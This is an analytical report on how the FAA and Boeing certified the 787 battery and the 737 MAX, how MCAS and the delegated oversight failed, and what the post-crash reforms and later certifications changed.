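Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. GS Yuasa had based the estimate on roughly 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed.

The weak step in the calculation was treating cells on the ground as equivalent to cells on an aircraft. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two were used, and cells on the ground do not go through repeated changes in altitude. The arithmetic itself could well have been sound. If 14,000 cells ran continuously for two years, they would accumulate about 245 million cell-hours. If none failed, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 per 245 million cell-hours, or 1 per 82 million. For a battery of eight cells, this comes to about 1 per 10 million hours.

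On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The aircraft was less than three weeks old. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. Firefighters took about an hour and 40 minutes to bring the fire under control, and one received a minor burn. On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet the same day.

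At that point the world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. The prediction can be compared with experience as follows:

- **Expected events:** 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.
- **Chance of two or more events if the prediction was right:** about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or 1 in 74,000.
- **Observed rate:** 2 in 52,000, or one event every 26,000 hours, which is about 385 times the prediction.

Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, about one event in 215,000 hours, is more than 45 times the prediction. Counting each aircraft's two batteries separately would halve these ratios, leaving the lower end still more than 22 times the prediction.

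The assumption about what a short circuit could do was also wrong. In Boston, one cell went into thermal runaway and the other seven followed. After the two events, American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions. The table compares their results, as the NTSB reports them, with those of the original test. UL is a product-testing organisation that worked with the NTSB, and JTSB is the Japan Transport Safety Board.

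| Test | Temperature | Case grounded, as on the aircraft | Runaway spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 50–59°F | No | No |
| JTSB | 86°F | No | No |
| JTSB | 86°F | Yes | Yes |
| JTSB | 158°F | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | 158°F | No | Yes |

Each row represents only one battery, so chance may have affected the results. Still, the pattern suggests that either heat or grounding was enough to make runaway spread, and GS Yuasa's test had neither. The highest test temperature, 158°F, was the battery's operating limit. Boeing had set that limit at the same level as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft, but the investigators found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.

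The rules did not allow a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and Boeing's assessment had found no such failure in the battery. But a short circuit in one cell is a single failure, and at Boston it led to a fire, which Boeing had classified as catastrophic. If Boeing had assumed that a short circuit could cause a fire, it would have had to change the design even if its predicted failure rate had been right.

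The investigators could not determine what had caused the short circuit. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and metal debris in the cells, and that the company's scans might not detect them. Boeing therefore redesigned the battery both to make a short circuit less likely and to limit the harm if one occurred, adding insulation between the cells, a sealed steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA allowed modified 787s to fly again in April 2013. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes a further battery event in January 2014, when a technician at Narita saw white smoke outside another Japan Airlines 787, where the new duct was meant to send it.

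### Who reviewed the battery

Boeing's representatives, acting for the FAA, witnessed the battery's qualification tests and reviewed GS Yuasa's tests and analyses. Boeing received its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in August 2009, a month before it completed the safety assessment. Its authorized representatives reviewed that assessment.

FAA engineers also reviewed the assessment. The agency had written the special conditions and approved the certification plan, the test programme and the use of the assessment to show compliance. It never required a test in which a cell went into thermal runaway.

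The NTSB found that neither group of reviewers had noticed the gap, partly because the assessment did not state the assumption explicitly or justify it. No document linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests, and the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA did not mention the assumption. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following called for extra caution in the analysis or the design when an important assumption could not be fully justified.

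Oversight of the suppliers was thin too. Before the fire, neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited GS Yuasa, though Thales had done so twice. The FAA had not selected the company for evaluation because the agency's Seattle office considered the battery a redundant system and therefore not critical. That reasoning makes much less sense for a battery that can catch fire than for one that can only stop working.

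A joint team from the FAA and Boeing reached a more favourable conclusion about the aircraft as a whole. In March 2014 it reported that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level", and that both organisations had effective processes for finding and correcting problems before and after certification. The team recommended that Boeing make sure its suppliers understood their responsibilities, and that the FAA adapt its oversight to manufacturers with long supply chains.

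The two reviews are partly compatible, because the joint team looked at the design, manufacture and assembly of the whole aircraft, and most of a 787 can be sound even if its battery is not. Boeing and the FAA also corrected the battery after it failed. The claim about finding problems before certification is harder to accept, since several reviews had missed the battery problem. The NTSB's judgement also deserves more weight because it was independent, whereas the joint team was assessing its own organisations' work.

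Delegation probably played a limited part in the battery failure. Boeing's representatives were reviewing their own employer's assumption, and an outsider might have been quicker to ask why a single test was enough. But the FAA's engineers, who were outsiders, had access to the same assessment and did not ask either. They also depended on the companies for the failure data and the nail test. If the FAA had taken all the reviews back from Boeing, its engineers would have had the same evidence and no more knowledge of batteries.

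The NTSB recommended better guidance and training for both groups of reviewers. It also recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent technical experts early in a project to advise on certifying new technology. In August 2014 the FAA replied that it was arranging internal meetings to decide how best to do this.

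## How the 737 MAX was certified

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, a year before the 787's battery failures, and the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing's safety case for MCAS rested on a poorly tested assumption about pilots, much as its case for the 787 battery had rested on one about short circuits.

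### What MCAS was for

Boeing had been planning to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft. It changed its mind in 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus A320s, half of which would have new fuel-efficient engines. One industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

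The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS was meant to counter this tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large.

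The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, tightening turns that airline pilots rarely fly. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds too, because the aircraft did not meet FAA requirements for behaviour near a stall. The redesign raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote in the opening letter of its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

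### The assumption about pilots

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. That classification made a single sensor acceptable, because the rule against single failures applies only to those that could be catastrophic.

The classification depended on how quickly pilots would respond. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that they would react to this kind of problem within four seconds. It also let Boeing assume that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately relieve them by re-trimming (resetting the stabiliser).

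In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing stated in its revised hazard assessment after the redesign that the event would be catastrophic if the pilot took longer than ten seconds to respond. Boeing therefore knew that its hazard classification held only if pilots responded quickly enough.

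A single slow response by a test pilot in a simulator is weak evidence about airline pilots in general. But a test pilot has more reason than most people to expect trouble in a simulator, and most airline pilots would not know that MCAS existed. It would have been sensible to run more tests with ordinary crews.

Boeing's tests also left out many of the effects of a failed sensor. A false reading sets off several other warnings while MCAS is moving the stabiliser. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that before certification it had not used a simulator to test the combination of failures that could lead to an unwanted MCAS activation, or the combined effect on the pilots. Boeing also had not repeated its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign.

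The two crashes and the flight before the first one tested the assumption. On 28 October 2018, the aircraft that crashed the next day had the same fault on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit but was not part of the operating crew, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Of the three crews involved in these flights, two lost the aircraft and the third had this pilot's help.

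Some people blamed the pilots and the airlines, with some justification, at least in Lion Air's case. The captain of the earlier flight did not record that his crew had cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and a mechanic supplied photographs of the sensor repair that were actually of another aircraft. But both pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. If a design is safe only with better crews than these, the manufacturer needs to tell airlines.

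### A derivative of a 1967 design

The FAA certified the MAX by amending the type certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967, rather than issuing a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, which governs such amendments, the parts of the design that the manufacturer changes, and any parts those changes affect, must normally meet the latest safety rules. The rest can stay under older ones. The manufacturer may also ask for an exception if complying with the latest rule would add little to safety or would be impractical. Boeing therefore certified the MAX against a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012.

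In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a "significant product level change", so the latest rules applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. Boeing had listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737. MCAS appeared briefly in the list, among the changes to flight-control software.

Boeing's most important exception was for the cockpit warnings. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults on a screen and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff wrote that the 737's existing warnings would not meet the latest rule, and that complying would put the programme's cost and schedule at risk. They planned to argue that compliance would cost too much for the safety it added. They wanted advice from the finance department on presenting the costs, and support from Boeing's own ODA unit members.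 The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion on the two flights.

A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary interviewed a wide range of experts and, in nearly every interview, asked some version of whether the FAA would have caught the problem with MCAS if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate. The experts consistently answered that a new certificate would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. In a letter to the Senate, a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid modern safety requirements, such as those on crew alerting.

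The engineer is right about the alerts, but the committee has a better case on MCAS itself. MCAS was new, and the rule already required Boeing to assess it. A new application would have used the same assumptions about pilots.

The derivative approach did harm less directly, though, by giving Boeing a reason to describe each change as small. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as one. The rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes worked together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process, and that it worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or the people flying the aircraft.

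### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

The table sets out the main events before the first crash, mostly as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports them.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS; at least four unit members learn of this | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency |
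| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agrees | The committee found no evidence that the unit member told the agency |
| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave | MCAS still depends on one sensor when the FAA certifies the aircraft |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the redesign; within hours Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agree to the removal without knowing of the redesign |
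| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings; colleagues discount them | The unit member does not tell the agency |
| August 2017 | Staff find that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most of the fleet; a unit member agrees to postpone the repair until 2020 | The agency learns of this after the Lion Air crash |

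The staff who met in June 2013 explained in the minutes that there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function. Training mattered commercially because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous model to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 on order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with that one customer.

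Boeing asked the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need to let it remove MCAS from the manual. They agreed in part because they knew only about a weaker version of the system. Leaving MCAS out of the manual then made it harder for them to learn more about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's training board was not fully aware of MCAS and so could not properly assess what pilots needed to know. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training without a simulator, which it expected to take about two hours. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign that strengthened MCAS with the request to remove it from the manual.

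AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard of the redesign, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training told investigators they had not. The FAA later conceded that poor communication with Boeing and inside the agency had left it with an incomplete understanding of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

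Boeing submitted its risk assessments for the system in November 2016 and January 2017, only months before certification, and left out its assumptions about how pilots would react. It never submitted a separate analysis that rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptably unlikely. Boeing considered that analysis an internal document, and the rules did not require the company to submit it.

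The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for its own staff. Late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Such delegation is ordinary for a system that seems minor, and MCAS seemed minor partly because of how Boeing had described it. Delegation made the problem worse, but the FAA was already relying on Boeing's account of MCAS when it delegated the approval.

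Boeing's unit members were competent enough to ask about the single sensor and about repeated activation, and a faulty sensor and repeated activations later brought down both aircraft. But they put their questions to colleagues, who said there was no problem, and the matter stayed inside the company. The House committee noted that some of these failures to inform the FAA did not break its rules. A unit member who finds a dangerous feature and fails to persuade the design team should have to tell the agency, whatever the feature's formal status.

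Nobody at Boeing seems to have known all the relevant facts either. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, approved the redesign but later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

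### The months between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling MAX pilots to follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it should not. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines three days later, after some had asked about it.

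In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people.

Fifteen crashes is far more than the rules allow. They limit the probability of a catastrophic condition to one in a billion per flight hour. If Boeing built 3,600 MAXs, roughly the number on order when the FAA certified the plane, and each flew 60,000 hours, the fleet would fly 216 million hours. A condition at the limit would cause about 0.2 crashes over those hours, and fifteen is about 70 times as many.

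The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify a grounding. The estimate may help explain the decision, because few MAXs were in service. About 250 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would fly roughly 200,000 hours in five months. At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash in that time was 1 or 2 percent. A manager who expected a fix within months, and who trusted the directive to help pilots in the meantime, could have thought this risk tolerable.

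However, by the same arithmetic, a fleet growing to that size had only about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash in its first 17 months, and it had already had one. This suggests treating the estimate as a minimum, although it does not by itself prove that the estimate was too low, because the FAA would not have made the estimate without a crash. The directive also relied on pilots recognising the problem quickly, which the Lion Air crew had just failed to do.

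In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began reviewing its own certification of MCAS, the first time the agency had analysed the system in detail. By 8 February the reviewers had written a draft in which they reported no breach of the rules and nothing that required correction, though they questioned the assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. Managers were still considering the draft when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

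Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes. The estimate was the agency's main calculation of the risk, and his unfamiliarity with its details a year later makes it difficult to say how carefully the agency weighed that risk.

### How the inquiries differed

At least five official inquiries examined how the FAA certified the MAX. They had different remits, which explains some of their disagreement.

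The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a factual timeline at the request of the Transportation Secretary and several members of Congress, and made no recommendations. Its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates the special committee's report to 16 January 2020.

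| Inquiry | Authors | Remit | Main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB, September 2019 | Independent accident investigators | Assumptions about pilots in safety assessments | Certification made too little use of tested methods for predicting how crews respond to failures and multiple alerts |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | A former NTSB chairman and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities | Certification of the flight-control system | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently |
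| Special committee, January 2020 | A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary | The FAA's certification process as a whole | The process, including delegation, was sound but needed improvement |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020 | Democratic staff | Design, certification and the response to the crashes | Boeing concealed information, and the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" because of regulatory capture |
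| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | The department's internal watchdog | The FAA's guidance and its oversight of Boeing's ODA | The FAA and Boeing followed the process, which still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS |

None of these reviews was entirely independent. Bahrami commissioned the international review and received its report, although its FAA members had not taken part in certifying the MAX. The special committee reported to the department that oversees the FAA. The House staff worked for politicians who wanted new legislation. The inspector general was more independent, but the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican leadership, later said that senior FAA officials may have obstructed his review.

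The inquiries agreed more than their language suggests, and most accepted that Boeing and the FAA had broadly followed the certification process. Two leading Republicans on the House committee took the inspector general's timeline as evidence that the process had been followed but had rested on assumptions that now needed review, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's*. The Democratic staff concluded more harshly that the regulatory system is broken if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months. These views are compatible, and the second follows fairly naturally from the first.

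The aircraft's compliance was also less clear than the FAA's draft suggested. The international reviewers wrote that Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete function in its submissions, which made compliance hard to assess. They asked the FAA to recheck whether the MAX met three regulations, including the one on demonstrating stalls.

The special committee and the international reviewers both supported delegation, but the international reviewers' support was conditional. They thought that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" as long as the FAA is adequately involved, and found that Boeing and the FAA had not met this condition on the MAX.

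### When managers overruled specialists

Poor oversight of MCAS does not by itself establish the House staff's charge of regulatory capture, because an agency can approve a system it does not understand without favouring anyone. The committee's leaders raised two cases that are stronger evidence in a November 2019 letter to the FAA. In both, FAA specialists understood the problem and their managers sided with Boeing.

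FAA specialists feared that if an engine broke apart, debris could cut the MAX's rudder cable and leave the pilots unable to control the rudder. They wanted Boeing to protect the cable better, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that a change would be impractical.

The other case concerned lightning protection on the 787. Boeing had removed some of the metal foil that protected the wing, which holds fuel. FAA specialists objected, and managers overruled them. By then Boeing had built about 40 aircraft with the change, so rejecting it would have been expensive.

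A manager can overrule a specialist without being captured by industry. Specialists disagree, and someone has to decide when a small risk justifies a costly repair. In the rudder case, the rules allowed arguments based on impracticality. No 737 MAX or 787 has crashed because of either decision, but both concern rare events, so a few years without an accident are weak evidence that either decision was safe.

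Still, in both cases the cost of changing an existing design counted in Boeing's favour, and the company could raise that cost by building first. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation in early 2020, 49 percent of the FAA employees who responded believed that nobody would address safety concerns, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting problems. The survey measured opinions at a time when the FAA was under heavy criticism, but the respondents had seen the decisions being made.

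According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing also "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests after the crashes. The tests, part of recertifying the MAX, measured how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had previously misjudged.

### Would a fully staffed FAA have found the fault?

The FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this might explain why too few of the agency's specialists had worked on the MAX. The agency also had very few experts on how people interact with machines. More staff might have caught the problem.

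More staff would have helped the FAA in some ways. It might have kept the final approval of MCAS instead of handing it to Boeing. An expert on pilots' behaviour might have asked for evidence that crews would respond within four seconds. The flight-test staff knew about the redesign, and if the agency had been less stretched, they might have told the engineers and training officials who needed to know.

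Boeing did not share the simulator result or the sensor analysis with the FAA, and it did not list MCAS as a significant change. A larger FAA team could not have reviewed the withheld material and would still have had to choose what to examine from the same list.

Boeing had plenty of engineers, and several raised the right questions, but the company still approved the design. After the Lion Air crash, FAA reviewers examined MCAS closely. They had a full description of the system and knew it had contributed to the crash, yet their draft found nothing to correct. They may have been lenient because they were judging their own office's work, but their finding suggests that a larger team working under the same rules before the crash could have read everything and still approved the aircraft.

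Hiring enough specialists would probably not have solved the problem by itself. The FAA would have had a much better chance if Boeing had also been required to disclose its assumptions and test results, and if FAA managers had been willing to demand a second sensor over the company's objections.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The charge was narrower than the House committee's criticisms because it concerned what Boeing's technical pilots had told that group about MCAS, not whether the design was safe. It also treated the FAA as the victim.

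Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. Prosecutors separately charged Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, rejected the plea deal. The two sides reached a new agreement in May 2025, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that the agreement held Boeing properly to account. Some of the victims' families asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

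## What the reforms after the 737 MAX changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, about a month after the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again. Before the crashes, Congress had mostly pressed the agency to certify faster and delegate more. The Act repealed two provisions of the 2018 reauthorization law that promoted those goals, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias 2021), a Congressional Research Service analysis.

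Congress kept the ODA programme, however, and left part of the 2018 law in force. If a company's manual predates that law, the FAA must still oversee the company by inspecting its delegated functions and acting on "validated inspection findings", according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. This wording favours leaving a delegation alone until an inspector finds a fault.

Most of the Act's provisions on delegation respond to something specific that went wrong with the MAX.

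### Choosing who acts for the FAA

In 2005 the FAA expected to stop reviewing companies' choices of ODA unit members once it trusted the companies to choose well. The Act reversed this plan. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code has required individual FAA approval for anyone joining the ODA unit of a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers. The agency has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, and may not delegate the decision to the company.

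The reforms restore part of the older system of designated engineering representatives (DERs), in which the FAA judged each engineer. The company still proposes each engineer, pays their salary and supervises their work.

The law also required the FAA to set minimum qualifications and then review whether existing unit members at airliner manufacturers met them, finishing within 18 months of starting the review. Boeing had more than 60 unit members for each engineer in the FAA office overseeing it. If those engineers had done the whole review, each would have had to assess nearly one member a week on top of their other work. That is enough time to compare a CV with a list of criteria, but probably not to reread the member's past findings.

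The FAA took the criteria from an old handbook, an order it had already cancelled. Its *Supportive Policy for Memorandum AVS60-FY24-PM04* reproduces that order's requirements for designated engineering representatives (DERs). The FAA's main order on organization designation authorization (ODA) still referred to the cancelled order. The agency released a draft replacement for the main order in July 2024 and was still revising it in March 2025, according to *Delegation Program Updates* (Lentz, 2025).

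In 2024 Congress extended the FAA's briefings on these approvals until September 2028. The FAA must explain each rejection and report any shortage of staff. The number of rejections would be useful, because an office that approves everyone may only be checking that the forms are complete. The FAA told a House committee that Congress also added annual training for unit members.

### Interference, direct contact and whistleblowers

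The FAA's rules had forbidden companies to interfere with ODA units since 2005. A section of the U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, now also subjects individual supervisors at airliner manufacturers to civil penalties.

The definition of interference is narrow. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, as well as other duties that conflict with a unit member's work for the FAA. Quietly giving a cautious engineer a smaller pay rise might not count. Members must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and sends the FAA its results, so the agency will often see the company's account of its own conduct.

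In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories. The report covers production rather than design.

The Act also forbids companies to stop unit members from talking to FAA staff, and requires the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise them. This answers a complaint by the FAA's unions that unit members had refused to discuss compliance in front of their managers. But the protection helps only if engineers choose to contact the FAA. On the MAX, a unit member who doubted MCAS after a test flight raised the matter with colleagues but never told the agency.

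The Act gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers the right to complain to the Labor Department if their employer punished them for reporting a safety violation, a right airline workers already had. It also provided for a voluntary safety reporting programme for the FAA's certification staff, some of whom had said they feared retribution.

### What the FAA must see and judge itself

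Boeing had described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and key FAA engineers did not know how powerful it had become. The Act requires a manufacturer seeking approval of an airliner to disclose any system that, like MCAS, can change the aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots, and to disclose the ways it can fail. Pilots' manuals must also describe such systems.

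A manufacturer that breaks the disclosure rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Simulator training for MAX pilots could have cost Boeing far more than that with Southwest Airlines alone, so the fine by itself would not have deterred Boeing much. The prospect of another criminal case is probably a stronger deterrent.

The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. The agency must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour for any critical design feature of an airliner, including a novel one, before it delegates findings of compliance or the review of a safety assessment. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with other failures, would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA can make an exception for routine tasks.

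One weakness of this provision is that it depends on how a failure is classified. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one class below "hazardous". If the FAA had relied on that classification, the mistake would have exempted MCAS from the limit, which is meant to catch such mistakes. The FAA has to question the classification, which is easier now that it should know what the system does.

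The law also required the FAA to review its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. The FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessments still lets applicants assume that pilots will respond correctly to a clear warning. The special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary recommended testing this assumption with ordinary pilots facing several warnings at once, and the reliability of the assessments depends heavily on whether applicants do so.

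### Safety management systems

A safety management system (SMS) is a company-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, assessing how serious they are, and checking whether the measures against them work. Airlines already had to have one. The Act extended the requirement to companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate.

According to Elias, the law called for the rule to let employees report hazards confidentially and without reprisal, and to require manufacturers to send the FAA summaries of those reports at least twice a year. The rule was also to require each manufacturer to have a code of ethics that makes safety its top priority.

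The FAA issued its final rule on safety management systems in April 2024, about 15 months after the deadline Congress had set. Boeing had begun setting up such a system before the rule required it, but by October 2024 the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's system was effective, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The inspector general made 16 recommendations for improving the agency's oversight of Boeing's production, and the FAA accepted them all.

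A safety management system (SMS) could have helped with MCAS, because a working hazard-reporting system might have told the MAX's chief engineer what some other Boeing engineers already knew. But an inspector can easily confirm that a company has a reporting system without learning whether its engineers trust it.

### The expert panel on Boeing

Congress wanted outsiders to examine this question at airliner manufacturers. The Act called for a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and companies with ODAs, plus a lawyer and two independent engineers. The panel could visit sites, read confidential records and interview employees if a majority of its members agreed. A finding needed the support of ten members, fewer than half the panel, but a recommendation needed 18, so any seven members could block one.

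The FAA was supposed to set up the panel within 30 days but did not name its members until January 2023, two years late. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and visited six company sites. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The FAA expert panel's 2024 report on Boeing found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written safety management system procedures followed international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not understand their part in them. Some of those interviewed, including members of Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization unit, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

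The panel was more positive about independence. Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. However, managers could still retaliate against unit members, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. These methods are less overt than the threats and harassment described in the interference law, so they would be hard to punish under it.

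The panel's evidence is better than Boeing's 2016 survey in one respect, because the panel could ask follow-up questions and check answers against company records. The panel did not measure how often retaliation happened or whether it had changed any finding of compliance, but even a mistaken fear of retaliation could affect what an engineer is willing to sign.

Boeing responded that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, but had more work to do. The FAA gave the company 90 days to produce an improvement plan that took account of the panel's report and an audit of its factories, and Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. By then the company was also under pressure because a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in January.

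The FAA has also renewed Boeing's ODA for shorter terms. In May 2022 it granted three years instead of the five Boeing had requested, and in May 2025 it granted another three. A short renewal gives the agency a scheduled chance to demand improvements without stopping the company's work. But refusing to renew would be as disruptive as suspending the ODA, so both sides know the FAA is unlikely to do it.

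### Certifying the 737-7 and 737-10

Certification of Boeing's next aircraft has taken longer under closer review. The 737-7 and 737-10 (also called the MAX 7 and MAX 10) are the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. The 777-9 is the first model of the 777X, a new version of Boeing's large twin-engined airliner.

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
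| 737-8, the model in both crashes | January 2016 | March 2017 | About 1 year |
| 737-7 | March 2018 | 3 August 2026 | About 8 years 5 months |
| 737-10 | June 2021 | 20 October 2026 | About 5 years 4 months |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | Nearly 7 years so far |

New requirements in the post-crash legislation "significantly prolonged" the 737-7's certification, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The MAX's 20-month grounding, the pandemic that followed, and technical problems that Boeing had to solve also delayed it.

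Some of the 737-7's delay came from missing paperwork of a kind that had also been missing for MCAS. In October 2022 the FAA told Boeing it could not finish reviewing some of the plane's safety assessments because they lacked information on what had been assumed about pilots in potentially catastrophic situations.

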